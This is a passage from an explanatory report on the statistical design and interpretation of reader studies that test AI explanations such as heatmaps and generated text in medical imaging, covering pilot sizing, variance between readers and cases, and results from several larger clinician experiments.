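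Correlations between clinicians' opinions and their results are even less certain. The correlation between how helpful clinicians found the explanations and how their error changed was −0.74, with a 95% interval from about −0.93 to −0.21. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so clinicians' opinions might account for anywhere from about 4% to 87% of the differences in benefit.

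The small sample also weakens the finding that nothing known beforehand predicted who would benefit. With ten people, a correlation has to be above 0.63 or below -0.63 to be significant. If the true correlation between experience and benefit were 0.5, which is strong by the standards of such research, the study would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it.

### Why more cases can't replace more readers

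Radiologists are expensive and old X-rays are cheap, so a team with ten radiologists might hope to gain precision by giving each of them several hundred cases. This helps, but only up to a point. Suppose $J$ readers all interpret the same $K$ cases with and without a heatmap. The uncertainty in the average benefit has three parts:

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{JK}$$

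Here $\sigma_R$ is how much the heatmap's benefit varies between readers, $\sigma_C$ is how much it varies between cases, and $\sigma_E$ covers all other variation, such as from a lapse of attention on one image. Adding cases shrinks the contributions of $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_E$ but not that of $\sigma_R$.

The table uses invented values of 8 percentage points for $\sigma_R$, 15 for $\sigma_C$ and 45 for $\sigma_E$. The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, which makes the studies with ten readers look slightly better than they are.

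| Readers | Cases | Standard error, in points | Smallest benefit with about 80% power, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 240 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 2.5 | 7 |
| 40 | 60 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 40 | 240 | 1.7 | 5 |

A study with 40 readers and 60 cases can detect a gain as well as one with 10 readers and unlimited cases. Even the largest study in the table could easily miss a gain of two points.

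Only more readings by a particular radiologist can show whether a heatmap harms her, so answering this requires more cases rather than more readers. Some of the variation among the ten sonographers must be noise from the limited set of images, and a test with more images would have shown how much.

### Treating readers as a sample

Radiology researchers call a study in which several readers interpret the same set of cases a multi-reader multi-case study. It usually has 4 to 10 radiologists, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. If the analyst treats the readers as fixed, the conclusions apply only to the people who took part, but if the analyst treats them as random, meaning as a sample from a wider population, the conclusions extend to similar clinicians. The analyst has to make the same choice for cases. A developer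 who hopes to sell software to other hospitals needs an analysis that treats both readers and cases as random.

A standard model for this purpose comes from Obuchowski and Rockette. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write it as

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The left side is the measured accuracy of reader $j$ under condition $i$. The overall average is $\mu$, the effect of the condition is $\tau_i$, and the reader's general skill is $R_j$. The interaction $(\tau R)_{ij}$ is how much more or less the condition helps this reader than it helps others. The errors $\epsilon_{ij}$ are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, so a hard case can lower several scores at once. General skill cancels out in a paired test, where each reader works under both conditions, but $(\tau R)_{ij}$ doesn't,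 and only more readers can average it out.

Hillis and Schartz worked through an example with data from five radiologists, who looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients, displayed in two ways. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. One display beat the other by 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many cases a new study would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05:

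| Readers | What is random | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Readers and cases | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | Readers and cases | 213 |
| 6 | Readers and cases | 170 |
| 8 | Readers and cases | 134 |
| 5 | Cases only | 126 |
| 5 | Readers only | 166 |

With five readers, treating them as fixed cuts the number of cases needed from 213 to 126, but the study can then support conclusions only about those five people. Three readers aren't enough even with 2,000 cases, because they give almost no information about how much radiologists in general vary. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, to generalise. They also want researchers to state which population their conclusions cover, which they say papers often fail to do.

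In the same example, with about 135 cases, a study that splits radiologists between the two conditions needs 20 of them to achieve the same power as eight who read under both.

A team that wants to show only that its heatmap does no harm cannot run a smaller study. In the same example, if the new display truly improves the area under the curve by 0.02 and the team wants to rule out a loss of 0.03 or more, it needs exactly as many readers and cases as it would to detect a difference of 0.05. If the display makes no difference, the team needs a larger study.

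Mixed models apply the same idea to single answers instead of each reader's overall score. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for areas under the curve and mixed models for accuracy. In their chest X-ray experiment, Kayser and colleagues used a mixed model that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) from the type of explanation, whether the advice was right and how clinically correct the explanation was. The model also adds a random amount for each participant and another for each image.

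The variance of these amounts was 0.059 for participants and 0.295 for images, so images differed much more in difficulty than participants did in skill. If the average participant has a 70% chance of being right on an image, a participant one standard deviation more skilled would have a 75% chance. On an image one standard deviation easier, the average participant would have an 80% chance. If an analysis ignores differences between images, an explanation could look helpful only because the images shown with it were easier. In the ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, the reverse may have happened, with harder images making explanations look less helpful than they were.

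However, the random amounts in this model describe only general skill and difficulty. The model has no counterpart to $(\tau R)_{ij}$, so it assumes that a given heatmap shifts every participant's log-odds by the same amount. If some people gain from heatmaps and others lose, as the sonographers' results suggest, the model's intervals for the average effect may be too narrow. Ten readers are too few to estimate this variation well, but it still affects the results if the analysis leaves it out.

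### Ten readers with six wrong cases each

A small sample affects estimates of over-reliance most, because they use only the cases with wrong advice. A pilot in which ten readers each see 20 cases, with wrong advice on six, yields 60 readings with wrong advice. If readers follow that advice in 24 of them (40%), treating the readings as independent gives a 95% interval of 28% to 52%.

The readings aren't independent, though. A trusting reader may follow the advice on all six cases, and a persuasive error may fool all ten readers. Let $\rho_R$ be the correlation between two answers by the same reader, and $\rho_C$ the correlation between two readers' answers on the same case. The variance is then larger by a factor of

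$$1 + (K-1)\rho_R + (J-1)\rho_C$$

If both correlations are 0.2, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 60 readings carry as much information as about 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 16% and 64%. Even this interval is too narrow, because six cases are too few to estimate how much cases vary.

This design has fewer wrong cases than readers, so adding cases helps more than adding readers. Doubling the wrong cases to 12 would give as much information as 24 independent readings, whereas doubling the readers to 20 would give as much as 21. It would be better still to give each reader a different set of six wrong cases. The last term of the formula would then be zero, and the 60 readings would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, but the team would have to find 60 errors with a reliable reference diagnosis instead of six.

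Comparing two conditions is even harder. Suppose readers follow wrong advice on 40% of 60 readings with advice alone and on 25% of another 60 with a heatmap. A fall of 15 points would matter to a hospital, but even if all 120 readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 32. Relative self-reliance uses even fewer readings because it excludes every case the reader initially got wrong.

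### Why significant pilot results are usually too large

A small study that finds a significant effect probably overestimates it. Given how much the sonographers' results varied, a change had to be at least 3.1 days to reach significance. If explanations actually reduce the error by 1.4 days, any significant reduction in such a study would be more than twice the true one, and a study with an estimate close to 1.4 days would report no significant effect.

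In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed a way to check how misleading a study's significant results are likely to be. They imagine repeating the study many times, assuming a realistic true effect based on outside evidence. They then calculate the power (the chance of a significant estimate), the chance that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction, and the exaggeration ratio (the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the effect). At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. If the true effect equals one standard error, power falls to 17% and, for normally distributed estimates, the ratio rises to about 2.5. The risk that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction becomes serious only when power is below about 10%.

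Even a large sample can give misleading results if the effect is tiny. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on birth ratios suggests that such differences rarely exceed one or two points. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the difference about eightfold.

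*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these quantities for both designing studies and interpreting results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and prefers measures such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would count as significant. In the sonographer study, the critical effect size is 3.1 days. The disagreement matters little to someone reading a pilot, because either approach shows that this design could only have reported a large effect. Results that barely reach significance, such as the p-value of 0.048 that Kyrimi and colleagues found with 16 clinicians, deserve the most suspicion.

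### Why the observed effect is a bad guide to the next study

Researchers often put the effect size from a pilot straight into the power calculation for a larger study. Kraemer and colleagues argued against this in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006). They wrote that researchers who do this will most likely abandon studies worth doing and underpower the ones they carry out.

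The sonographers' figures show how both outcomes can happen. Suppose explanations truly reduce the error by 3 days, which takes about 19 readers to detect. In roughly one pilot in six, the estimate would be 4.4 days or more by chance. A team that believed this estimate would recruit ten readers or fewer for the main study and have at best an even chance of detecting the real effect. In another one in six, the estimate would be 1.6 days or less, and the team would calculate that it needs at least 57 readers and might well give up.

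*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) describes simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers continued to a main trial only if the pilot's estimate exceeded the smallest effect that matters, set at 0.25 standard deviations. Researchers still went on to a main trial after 19% of pilots when the treatment had no effect, and wrongly stopped after 19% of pilots when the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations.

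Using the confidence interval instead of the estimate doesn't solve the problem. Sim simulated 20 pilots of 34 people each, in which the true effect was two and a half times the smallest important one. If researchers had run a main trial only when the whole interval lay above the smallest important effect, nine of the 20 pilots would have led them not to run one. A looser rule requires only that the interval include that effect, but when the estimate falls short of it, a smaller pilot is more likely to pass because its interval is wider. Sim cites a pilot that tested splints on 12 stroke survivors, in which the researchers judged a main trial worthwhile partly because very wide intervals included the improvement they hoped for.

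*Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health's centre for complementary medicine (NCCIH), lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations as a common misuse of pilots.

### What to plan with instead

Sim instead proposes separating the effect a study might find from the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which is a clinical judgement. For a heatmap, the team would ask clinicians how much accuracy would have to improve to justify the extra reading time and the cost of the software. If obstetric specialists said that an explanation of a fetal age estimate wasn't worth showing unless it cut the average error by 3 days, the team would plan the study to detect a 3-day reduction, whatever the pilot found.

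Hillis and Schartz also start from the smallest clinically relevant effect. They then calculate how many readers and cases are needed, check whether the team can afford them, and adjust the plan until it is workable. If a team can afford only a study planned around a larger effect, they advise looking for more money first.

Gelman and Carlin warn against planning a study around the smallest effect that matters, because the true effect may be smaller still and the study would then be too small to measure it. Missing an effect too small to matter does a hospital little harm. The danger is that such a study finds a significant result by luck and reports an inflated effect, so the team should publish the interval and the smallest effect it planned for, as well as whether the result was significant.

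A pilot can still help estimate how much results vary. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) repeats Kraemer's suggestion to take estimates only from the control condition. A paired reader study cannot fully follow this suggestion, because its sample size depends on how much the change between conditions varies across readers, and measuring that change requires both conditions. The team can keep the standard deviation of the changes and discard their mean.

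A sample of ten readers gives a poor estimate even of the spread. The 95% interval for the sonographers' standard deviation runs from 3.0 to 7.9 days, so the number of readers required to detect an effect of 3 days, estimated at 19, could be anywhere from 10 to 56. Sim points out that researchers can guard against underestimating the spread by inflating the estimate. Planning with a standard deviation 30% larger than the observed one raises the number of readers from 19 to 29, and gives about an 80% chance that the planned standard deviation is at least as large as the true one. *Guidance for using pilot studies to inform the design of intervention trials* recommends repeating the sample size calculation under several plausible assumptions. In its example, the sample size required for 90% power varied from 392 to 692.

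Power is easier to estimate by simulation than by formula when readers see different cases under different conditions and the advice is sometimes wrong. The researcher writes a program that simulates readers of varying skill, cases of varying difficulty and a heatmap with the smallest worthwhile effect, and generates an answer for every reading. She analyses these answers exactly as she plans to analyse the real data, and notes whether the result is significant. After a thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power to within about 2.5 percentage points. She can then change the number of readers, the number of cases or the share of wrong advice and run the program again.

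Kayser and colleagues ran four pilot studies for their X-ray experiment, fed the estimated effects into a simulation with their mixed model, and found that about 80 participants would be enough. They recruited 85, out of 223 people who completed the screening form. Kraemer and colleagues warned against taking effects from pilots, but Kayser and colleagues also drew on earlier published work, which gives some protection against a single pilot that overestimated the effect by chance. Eighty participants with 20 cases per condition is a useful comparison for a pilot of ten.

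Simulation can also test how reliable a pilot is for planning a larger study. *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning* simulates 100 researchers who each draw a pilot sample of 20 to 40 people from the same population and use it to calculate how large the main study should be. If their answers differ widely, a single real pilot is an unreliable basis for choosing the main study's size.

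### Rules of thumb and the CONSORT extension

Published rules for the size of a pilot range from 12 people per group to 60. Montgomery (2025), in *Sample size justification in feasibility studies*, traces most of them to the aim of estimating a standard deviation well enough to plan a trial. Julious suggested 12 per group, and Sim and Lewis suggested at least 50 in all. Teare and colleagues suggested 35 per group for measurements and 60 per group for yes-or-no outcomes. Later authors credited Browne with a rule of 30 but omitted Browne's warning that 30 may be too few unless the effect is large.

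Adding readers to a pilot makes its estimate of the standard deviation more precise. With ten readers, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 31% below the estimate to 83% above it. With 30, the range narrows to between 20% below and 34% above, and with 50, to between 16% below and 25% above. Even a pilot with 50 readers lacks the power to show that an explanation works.

Rules that set one pilot size for every study also ignore the size of the main study. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, showed that a larger pilot allows a smaller main trial, because the team can estimate the spread of outcomes more precisely and needs less of a safety margin. For a main trial with 90% power, they recommend a pilot with 75 people per group if the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, 25 if it is 0.2, 15 if it is 0.5 and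 10 if it is 0.8. These figures are for trials with separate groups, so they don't transfer directly to a study in which each reader works under both conditions.

The main reporting standard is an extension of CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for randomised trials. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) covers randomised pilots that prepare for a larger randomised trial, including crossover designs. It therefore covers a reader study that randomly assigns readers to different orders of conditions, if a larger trial is to follow. It does not cover studies in which everyone follows the same order, although Eldridge and colleagues think many of the principles still apply.

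The extension treats a pilot as a way to find out whether and how to run the main trial. Authors should identify the study as a pilot in the title, give a reason for the number of participants, and judge the results against the pilot's own objectives. Eldridge and colleagues advise against formal tests of whether the treatment works. If authors report its effect, they should give an estimate with a 95% interval and no p-value. The extension also drops the checklist's usual item on subgroup analyses, which would rule out comparing a pilot's two least experienced readers with its two most experienced.

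It also includes an item for the criteria, set in advance, for deciding whether to go on. Montgomery explains why a simple threshold works badly. If the threshold is that 80% of participants return for the second session, and exactly 80% of the population would return, a pilot will fall short about half the time. With ten readers, the pilot passes 68% of the time, because exactly eight returning counts as a pass. But if only 60% of readers would return, the pilot still passes 17% of the time. With four independent criteria like this, a sound study would meet all of them only about one time in five.

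Many teams use a traffic-light system instead. They go ahead if the result is green, stop if it is red, and try to fix the design if it falls in the amber zone between them. Montgomery warns that the zones must make practical sense. Under one published protocol, a trial that needed complete data from 300 people would have had to screen 860 at the green edge of the amber zone and 3,000 at the red edge, so much of the amber zone was probably unworkable.

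One criterion for a heatmap pilot might be how often readers change an answer that conflicts with the advice. In the earlier example of 3 changes in 60 conflicts, the interval for the rate runs from 1% to 14% even if the answers are independent. A main study that needed 50 changed answers per condition would require about 360 conflicts if the rate were 14% and 5,000 if it were 1%. A sensible amber rule would be to run a second small pilot, in which readers see the advice from the start, before recruiting 80 radiologists.

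## Larger randomised experiments

A few teams have tested explanations on far more clinicians than a pilot can recruit. Three of these experiments, published between 2024 and 2026, involved 76, 85 and 153 clinicians, and the largest also tested hundreds of medical students and lay people. The precision of the results depends on how many people saw each condition and how often the advice was wrong, as well as on the total number of participants.

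### Text, heatmaps and wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues ran the earliest of the three, the chest X-ray experiment planned using four pilots. The 85 participants each read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: advice alone, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The advice was wrong for 30% of the X-rays, so each condition produced about 510 readings with wrong advice, compared with 60 in a pilot of ten readers.

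The written explanations came from a language component attached to the image classifier. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it described the location, severity and certainty of a finding much as a radiologist would.

Accuracy over all the X-rays didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less often with text than with both together. Text seems to have made people slightly more likely to agree with the AI in general. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% in the other conditions. If advice is right 70% of the time, a gain of only 2.7 points when it is right would cancel a loss of 6.2 points when it is wrong, so text could easily do this harm without lowering overall accuracy.

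Kayser and colleagues then took into account the radiologists' ratings of how clinically correct each explanation was. Even when the advice is wrong, an explanation might accurately describe a hazy area that the AI has mistaken for bleeding in the lung. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
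|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice (the "revealing" and "convincing" cases). In these cases, participants who saw both a heatmap and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those with advice alone, 4.5 points more accurate than those with only a heatmap and 7.1 points more accurate than those with only text. In the mismatched cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept wrong advice with misleading text than with no explanation.

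To account for the number of comparisons, Kayser and colleagues repeated the tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Some effects were then no longer significant, and the only one the researchers name as still significant is the benefit of a heatmap and text together in the matched cases. The finding that text causes over-reliance is less secure, although Xu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in lay people.

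The remaining benefit is also hard to use, because clinicians don't know whether the advice is right and so can't choose to look at explanations only in the matched cases. The researchers also didn't assign the correctness of explanations at random, because each explanation came with its image. Their baseline for "more correct" explanations was readings with advice alone on images whose explanations had scored well on average. These weren't exactly the same images as in the other conditions, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the images.

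### What readers preferred and what helped them

After finishing all 80 X-rays, the participants ranked the four versions of the AI, which they still took for different models.

| Version | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

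Participants ranked text best on average and heatmaps worst, yet they handled wrong advice better with heatmaps. They also thought the model with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the advice was equally accurate in every condition. A developer who ran only a preference study would have chosen text and dropped the heatmap. The interviews and ratings that most pilots collect can mislead developers in the same way, and this sample was large enough to measure both preference and performance.

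Preferences weren't entirely misleading, however. Slightly more people ranked the combination first than text, and the combination did best in the matched cases. Participants also rated how useful the explanation was for each X-ray, and they gave higher ratings on cases they got right than on cases they got wrong. That link was about equally strong for all three kinds of explanation.

In the ratings for single cases, when participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were. Presumably they took colour in a senseless place as a sign that something had gone wrong. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern. They also depended more on whether the participant agreed with the advice than ratings of heatmaps did, which fits the tendency of clinicians in interviews to praise explanations that confirm their own view.

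Explanations also slowed participants down. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. A radiologist reading a hundred X-rays a day would spend about 11 more minutes with text than with advice alone, without an overall gain in accuracy.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on skin disease, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Their December 2025 preprint contains the detailed figures. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, which combined four displays with two orders of working. Every display showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One showed nothing else, and each of the others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images from the training data, or a short text. Participants either answered before they saw the AI's output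 or saw it from the start.

The researchers generated the text by sending each photograph and their own classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and asking it to give reasons for the diagnosis. It did so whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. The text could describe the skin, but it was not strictly an explanation of the classifier, because GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings and could describe how it reached its diagnosis only by chance.

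The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each display.

| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
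| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI a little more, whether or not the AI was right. The effect of the heatmap was less than one point in either direction, which could easily be chance. Text had the largest effect, widening the gap between the results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points compared with advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6, p = 0.032). Because the researchers compared three explanations with advice alone, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.017, so even this result is not firm.

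Text explanations produced the best overall score only because the AI was usually right. They do more harm than advice alone when the AI is wrong, but on these figures they still give better overall results whenever the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. Few developers would release a model less accurate than that, so text explanations would nearly always score higher than advice alone in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

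Lay people also paid little attention to the quality of the text. When the advice was right, text that three dermatologists had rated poor helped lay people about 11 points more than heatmaps they had rated poor. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), MIT's account of the published study, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from the lead author's department, gives the published gain and loss with text as about 13% and 21%, in line with the preprint.

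### Physicians with the same explanations

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with most of the cases drawn from four diseases that doctors diagnose less well on dark skin. The preprint gives these gains from the AI, in percentage points:

| Display | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis among the three |
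|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone and gained least from text. The first column is consistent with this, but in the second column the heatmap did better than advice alone. In the first column, none of the explanations differed significantly from advice alone. The difference for text was −8.1 points (95% interval −20.7 to +4.4), and the interval for heatmaps ran from about −20 to +9. The experiment is therefore too imprecise to show whether adding a heatmap to advice does serious harm, has no effect or helps a good deal.

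The intervals are wide because the design split the 153 physicians into eight groups. Only about half answered before seeing the AI, so the gains must come from that half. If the groups were equal in size, that leaves about 19 physicians for each display. Different physicians saw each display, which adds noise to the comparison. A difference between two displays would have to be about 18 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

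Neither type of explanation raised physicians' confidence significantly more than advice alone did. Confidence rose significantly with heatmaps (2.8 points) and with text (3.5 points) but not with advice alone (1.8 points), and the differences between these increases are very small. Looking only at which increases were significant could mislead readers into concluding that the explanations themselves raised confidence.

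Physicians also made limited use of good advice. They put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it, although the AI was right on about 79% of the cases. None of the explanations clearly reduced this under-reliance, and text explanations may have made it worse.

The researchers selected photographs to reach the 79% figure. In their own tests, the model recognised the four main diseases only 48% of the time on average, so a clinic using it on ordinary patients would see far more wrong advice than the physicians in the experiment did.

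### Were the physicians really resistant to bad advice?

The most widely reported finding is that wrong advice barely affected physicians. Their accuracy on those cases changed by no more than about two points with any display, while lay people's fell by 15 to 21 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, because physicians can check an explanation against what they already know. This is plausible and agrees with how clinicians say they use explanations, but the experiment is poorly suited to showing it.

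The first difficulty is the floor effect mentioned earlier. Each physician saw wrong advice on two or three cases, so a group of 19 gave about 48 readings. If physicians were right on 11.5% of these before they saw the AI, wrong advice could turn only five or six of the group's correct answers into errors. Lay people started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

Accuracy also misses some of the harm from wrong advice. Suppose a photograph shows the rash of Lyme disease and a physician writes "ringworm". The AI suggests pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, and she changes her answer to that. Her score stays the same because she was wrong both times. This can't happen to lay people choosing between two answers, because anyone who switches to the wrong answer gives up the correct one.

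Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They labelled a participant "deferential" if all her correct answers came on cases where the AI was also correct. Physicians were deferential less often than students, by 6.7 points after adjustment (p = 0.037), and people who knew more about skin disease were deferential less often than those who knew less.

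But this label partly measures skill. Take a physician of average ability who ignores the AI completely whenever it is wrong. The chance that she nevertheless gets two such cases wrong is

$$(1-0.115)^2 = 0.78$$

and for three cases it is 69%. Most physicians who resisted every piece of bad advice would therefore still count as deferential. A more skilled physician is more likely to get one of the cases right and escape the label, even if she is no more sceptical. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential physicians had been 19 points less accurate at the start. People with little skill will tend to fall into the deferential group by definition.

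The problem is smaller for lay people. Someone who is right 70% of the time and ignores the AI has only a 9% chance of answering both wrong-advice cases incorrectly, so the label is better evidence of whether she followed the AI.

Columbia DBMI states that resistance rose directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's figures don't show a steady increase. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were deferential 16 points less often, while those with more than 20 years were deferential only 3 points less often, a difference that was not significant. Participants may also have misreported details about themselves. The researchers recruited physicians through clinical networks and online platforms, and their tables include an age group under 18, so at least one participant seems to have given an impossible age.

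The same data would allow a better test. Every physician who answered first gave diagnoses both before and after seeing the AI, so the researchers could count how often physicians adopted a wrong diagnosis they hadn't listed before. That measure would work even for physicians who began with the wrong answer.

### Seeing the advice first

Answering before seeing the AI's output made little difference to final accuracy. Physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the output from the start, with an interval from −9.1 to +5.0. For lay people, the difference was half a point.

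Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people answer first, because more participants were deferential when the AI came first. Among physicians who saw text, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher, which Columbia DBMI describes as particularly strong deference. In a group of 19, that is three or four people. After adjustment, the difference was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.15), and it depends on the same doubtful label.

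Answering before seeing the advice may still be a sensible precaution, but the veterinary radiologists who did so in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues made less use of good advice. The primary care physicians already neglected most of the good advice, so it isn't obvious which risk is greater for them.

### Seventy-six dermatologists

Dermatologists know much more about skin than primary care physicians do, so they are better able to check an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues first tested an AI that gave explanations specific to melanomas and moles. Dermatologists trusted the AI more and felt more confident with the explanations than with advice alone. According to Xu and colleagues, that study found no significant difference in accuracy. Taken alone, the study would be another case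 of clinicians liking explanations that didn't help them.

The team's later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a difference. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions with advice alone and with advice plus explanations, while a webcam or a dedicated eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with advice alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013).

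The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.0 points for this gain. That is roughly one-sixth as wide as the interval for heatmaps among Xu and colleagues' physicians, although there were only half as many dermatologists as physicians. The interval is narrower mainly because each dermatologist worked under both conditions.

Individual results varied widely, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time, so this cruder test is less conclusive than the comparison of averages. Some of the 20 may have got worse by chance, but the results don't justify promising an individual dermatologist that explanations will help.

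If the dermatologists always worked with explanations second, practice could also account for a gain this small. The eye tracking doesn't show whether the explanations caused the gain. Dermatologists paused their gaze more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that these cases took more mental effort, but that could happen with or without a helpful explanation.

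A pilot would almost certainly have missed an effect of this size. The dermatologists' changes in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, so a paired study would need about 95 dermatologists for an 80% chance of detecting the same gain. With ten dermatologists, a gain would have had to be at least 6.9 points to be statistically significant, more than twice what the larger study found.

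### Where the pilots hold up

The results of the larger experiments mostly match those of the sonographer pilot, in which the model's estimates helped clinicians far more than the explanations did. Among the primary care physicians, advice alone added 25.8 points to accuracy, and no explanation significantly improved on it. Among lay people, advice added 4.8 points and a heatmap added less than one point more. The dermatologists gained 2.8 points from explanations, the clearest benefit of the three experiments. Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference.

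The larger experiments give much less support to the reported halving of automation bias in Milan, a fall of about 18 points. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice reduced lay people's accuracy slightly more with heatmaps than without them. Kayser and colleagues found heatmaps safer than text, but only by 6.2 points, and reported no protection as large as that reported in Milan. Neither experiment used breast radiologists, so the Milan result could still be right for mammography. But both showed participants a model's real mistakes with the explanations generated for them, whereas the heatmaps in Milan may have revealed that the advice had been altered.

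Earlier X-ray studies were just as mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite two from 2023. Gaube and colleagues found that visual explanations improved diagnosis by physicians who weren't specialists in the task, while Tang and colleagues found that maps of where an AI had located lung nodules did not improve performance. The two results are hard to compare because Tang's maps may have been more like a detector's boxes than an explanation of the model.

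Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kayser and colleagues included a sham explanation, so these results don't show that the content of an explanation is what matters. Text that gives fluent reasons for any diagnosis might persuade people just because it is fluent. A sham, such as a well-written description that would fit any mole, would have tested this directly.

Whether explanations help seems to depend on whether they look worse when the model's advice is wrong. Before recruiting a large sample, a team can check this by asking a few specialists who know the correct diagnoses to rate the explanations for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. If the specialists rate both sets equally well, the explanations will give readers little reason to reject wrong advice, and a larger experiment is unlikely to find that they help.

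## Reviews of the literature and evidence from clinical use

Explanations look more successful in literature reviews than in the larger experiments. In the most relevant review, Ud Din and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported better performance. These counts are weak evidence that explanations help, because of how the researchers ran the studies and how the reviewers counted them.

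### What the studies measured, and on whom

The 2025 review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues is broader, covering 82 user studies from across healthcare, with patients as well as clinicians as users. The reviewers started their final check with 274 papers on healthcare applications. They dropped 84 that contained no user study, 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, and 18 whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions. They also dropped 19 that used a simulated AI, which keeps the review close to real software but excludes experiments with invented advice.

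Ud Din and colleagues counted how many of their 51 imaging studies addressed each quality, how many used a dedicated measure such as a rating scale or an accuracy score, and how many of those favoured explanations:

| Quality | Addressed it | Used a dedicated measure | Favoured explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 41 | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 36 | 33 | 24 |
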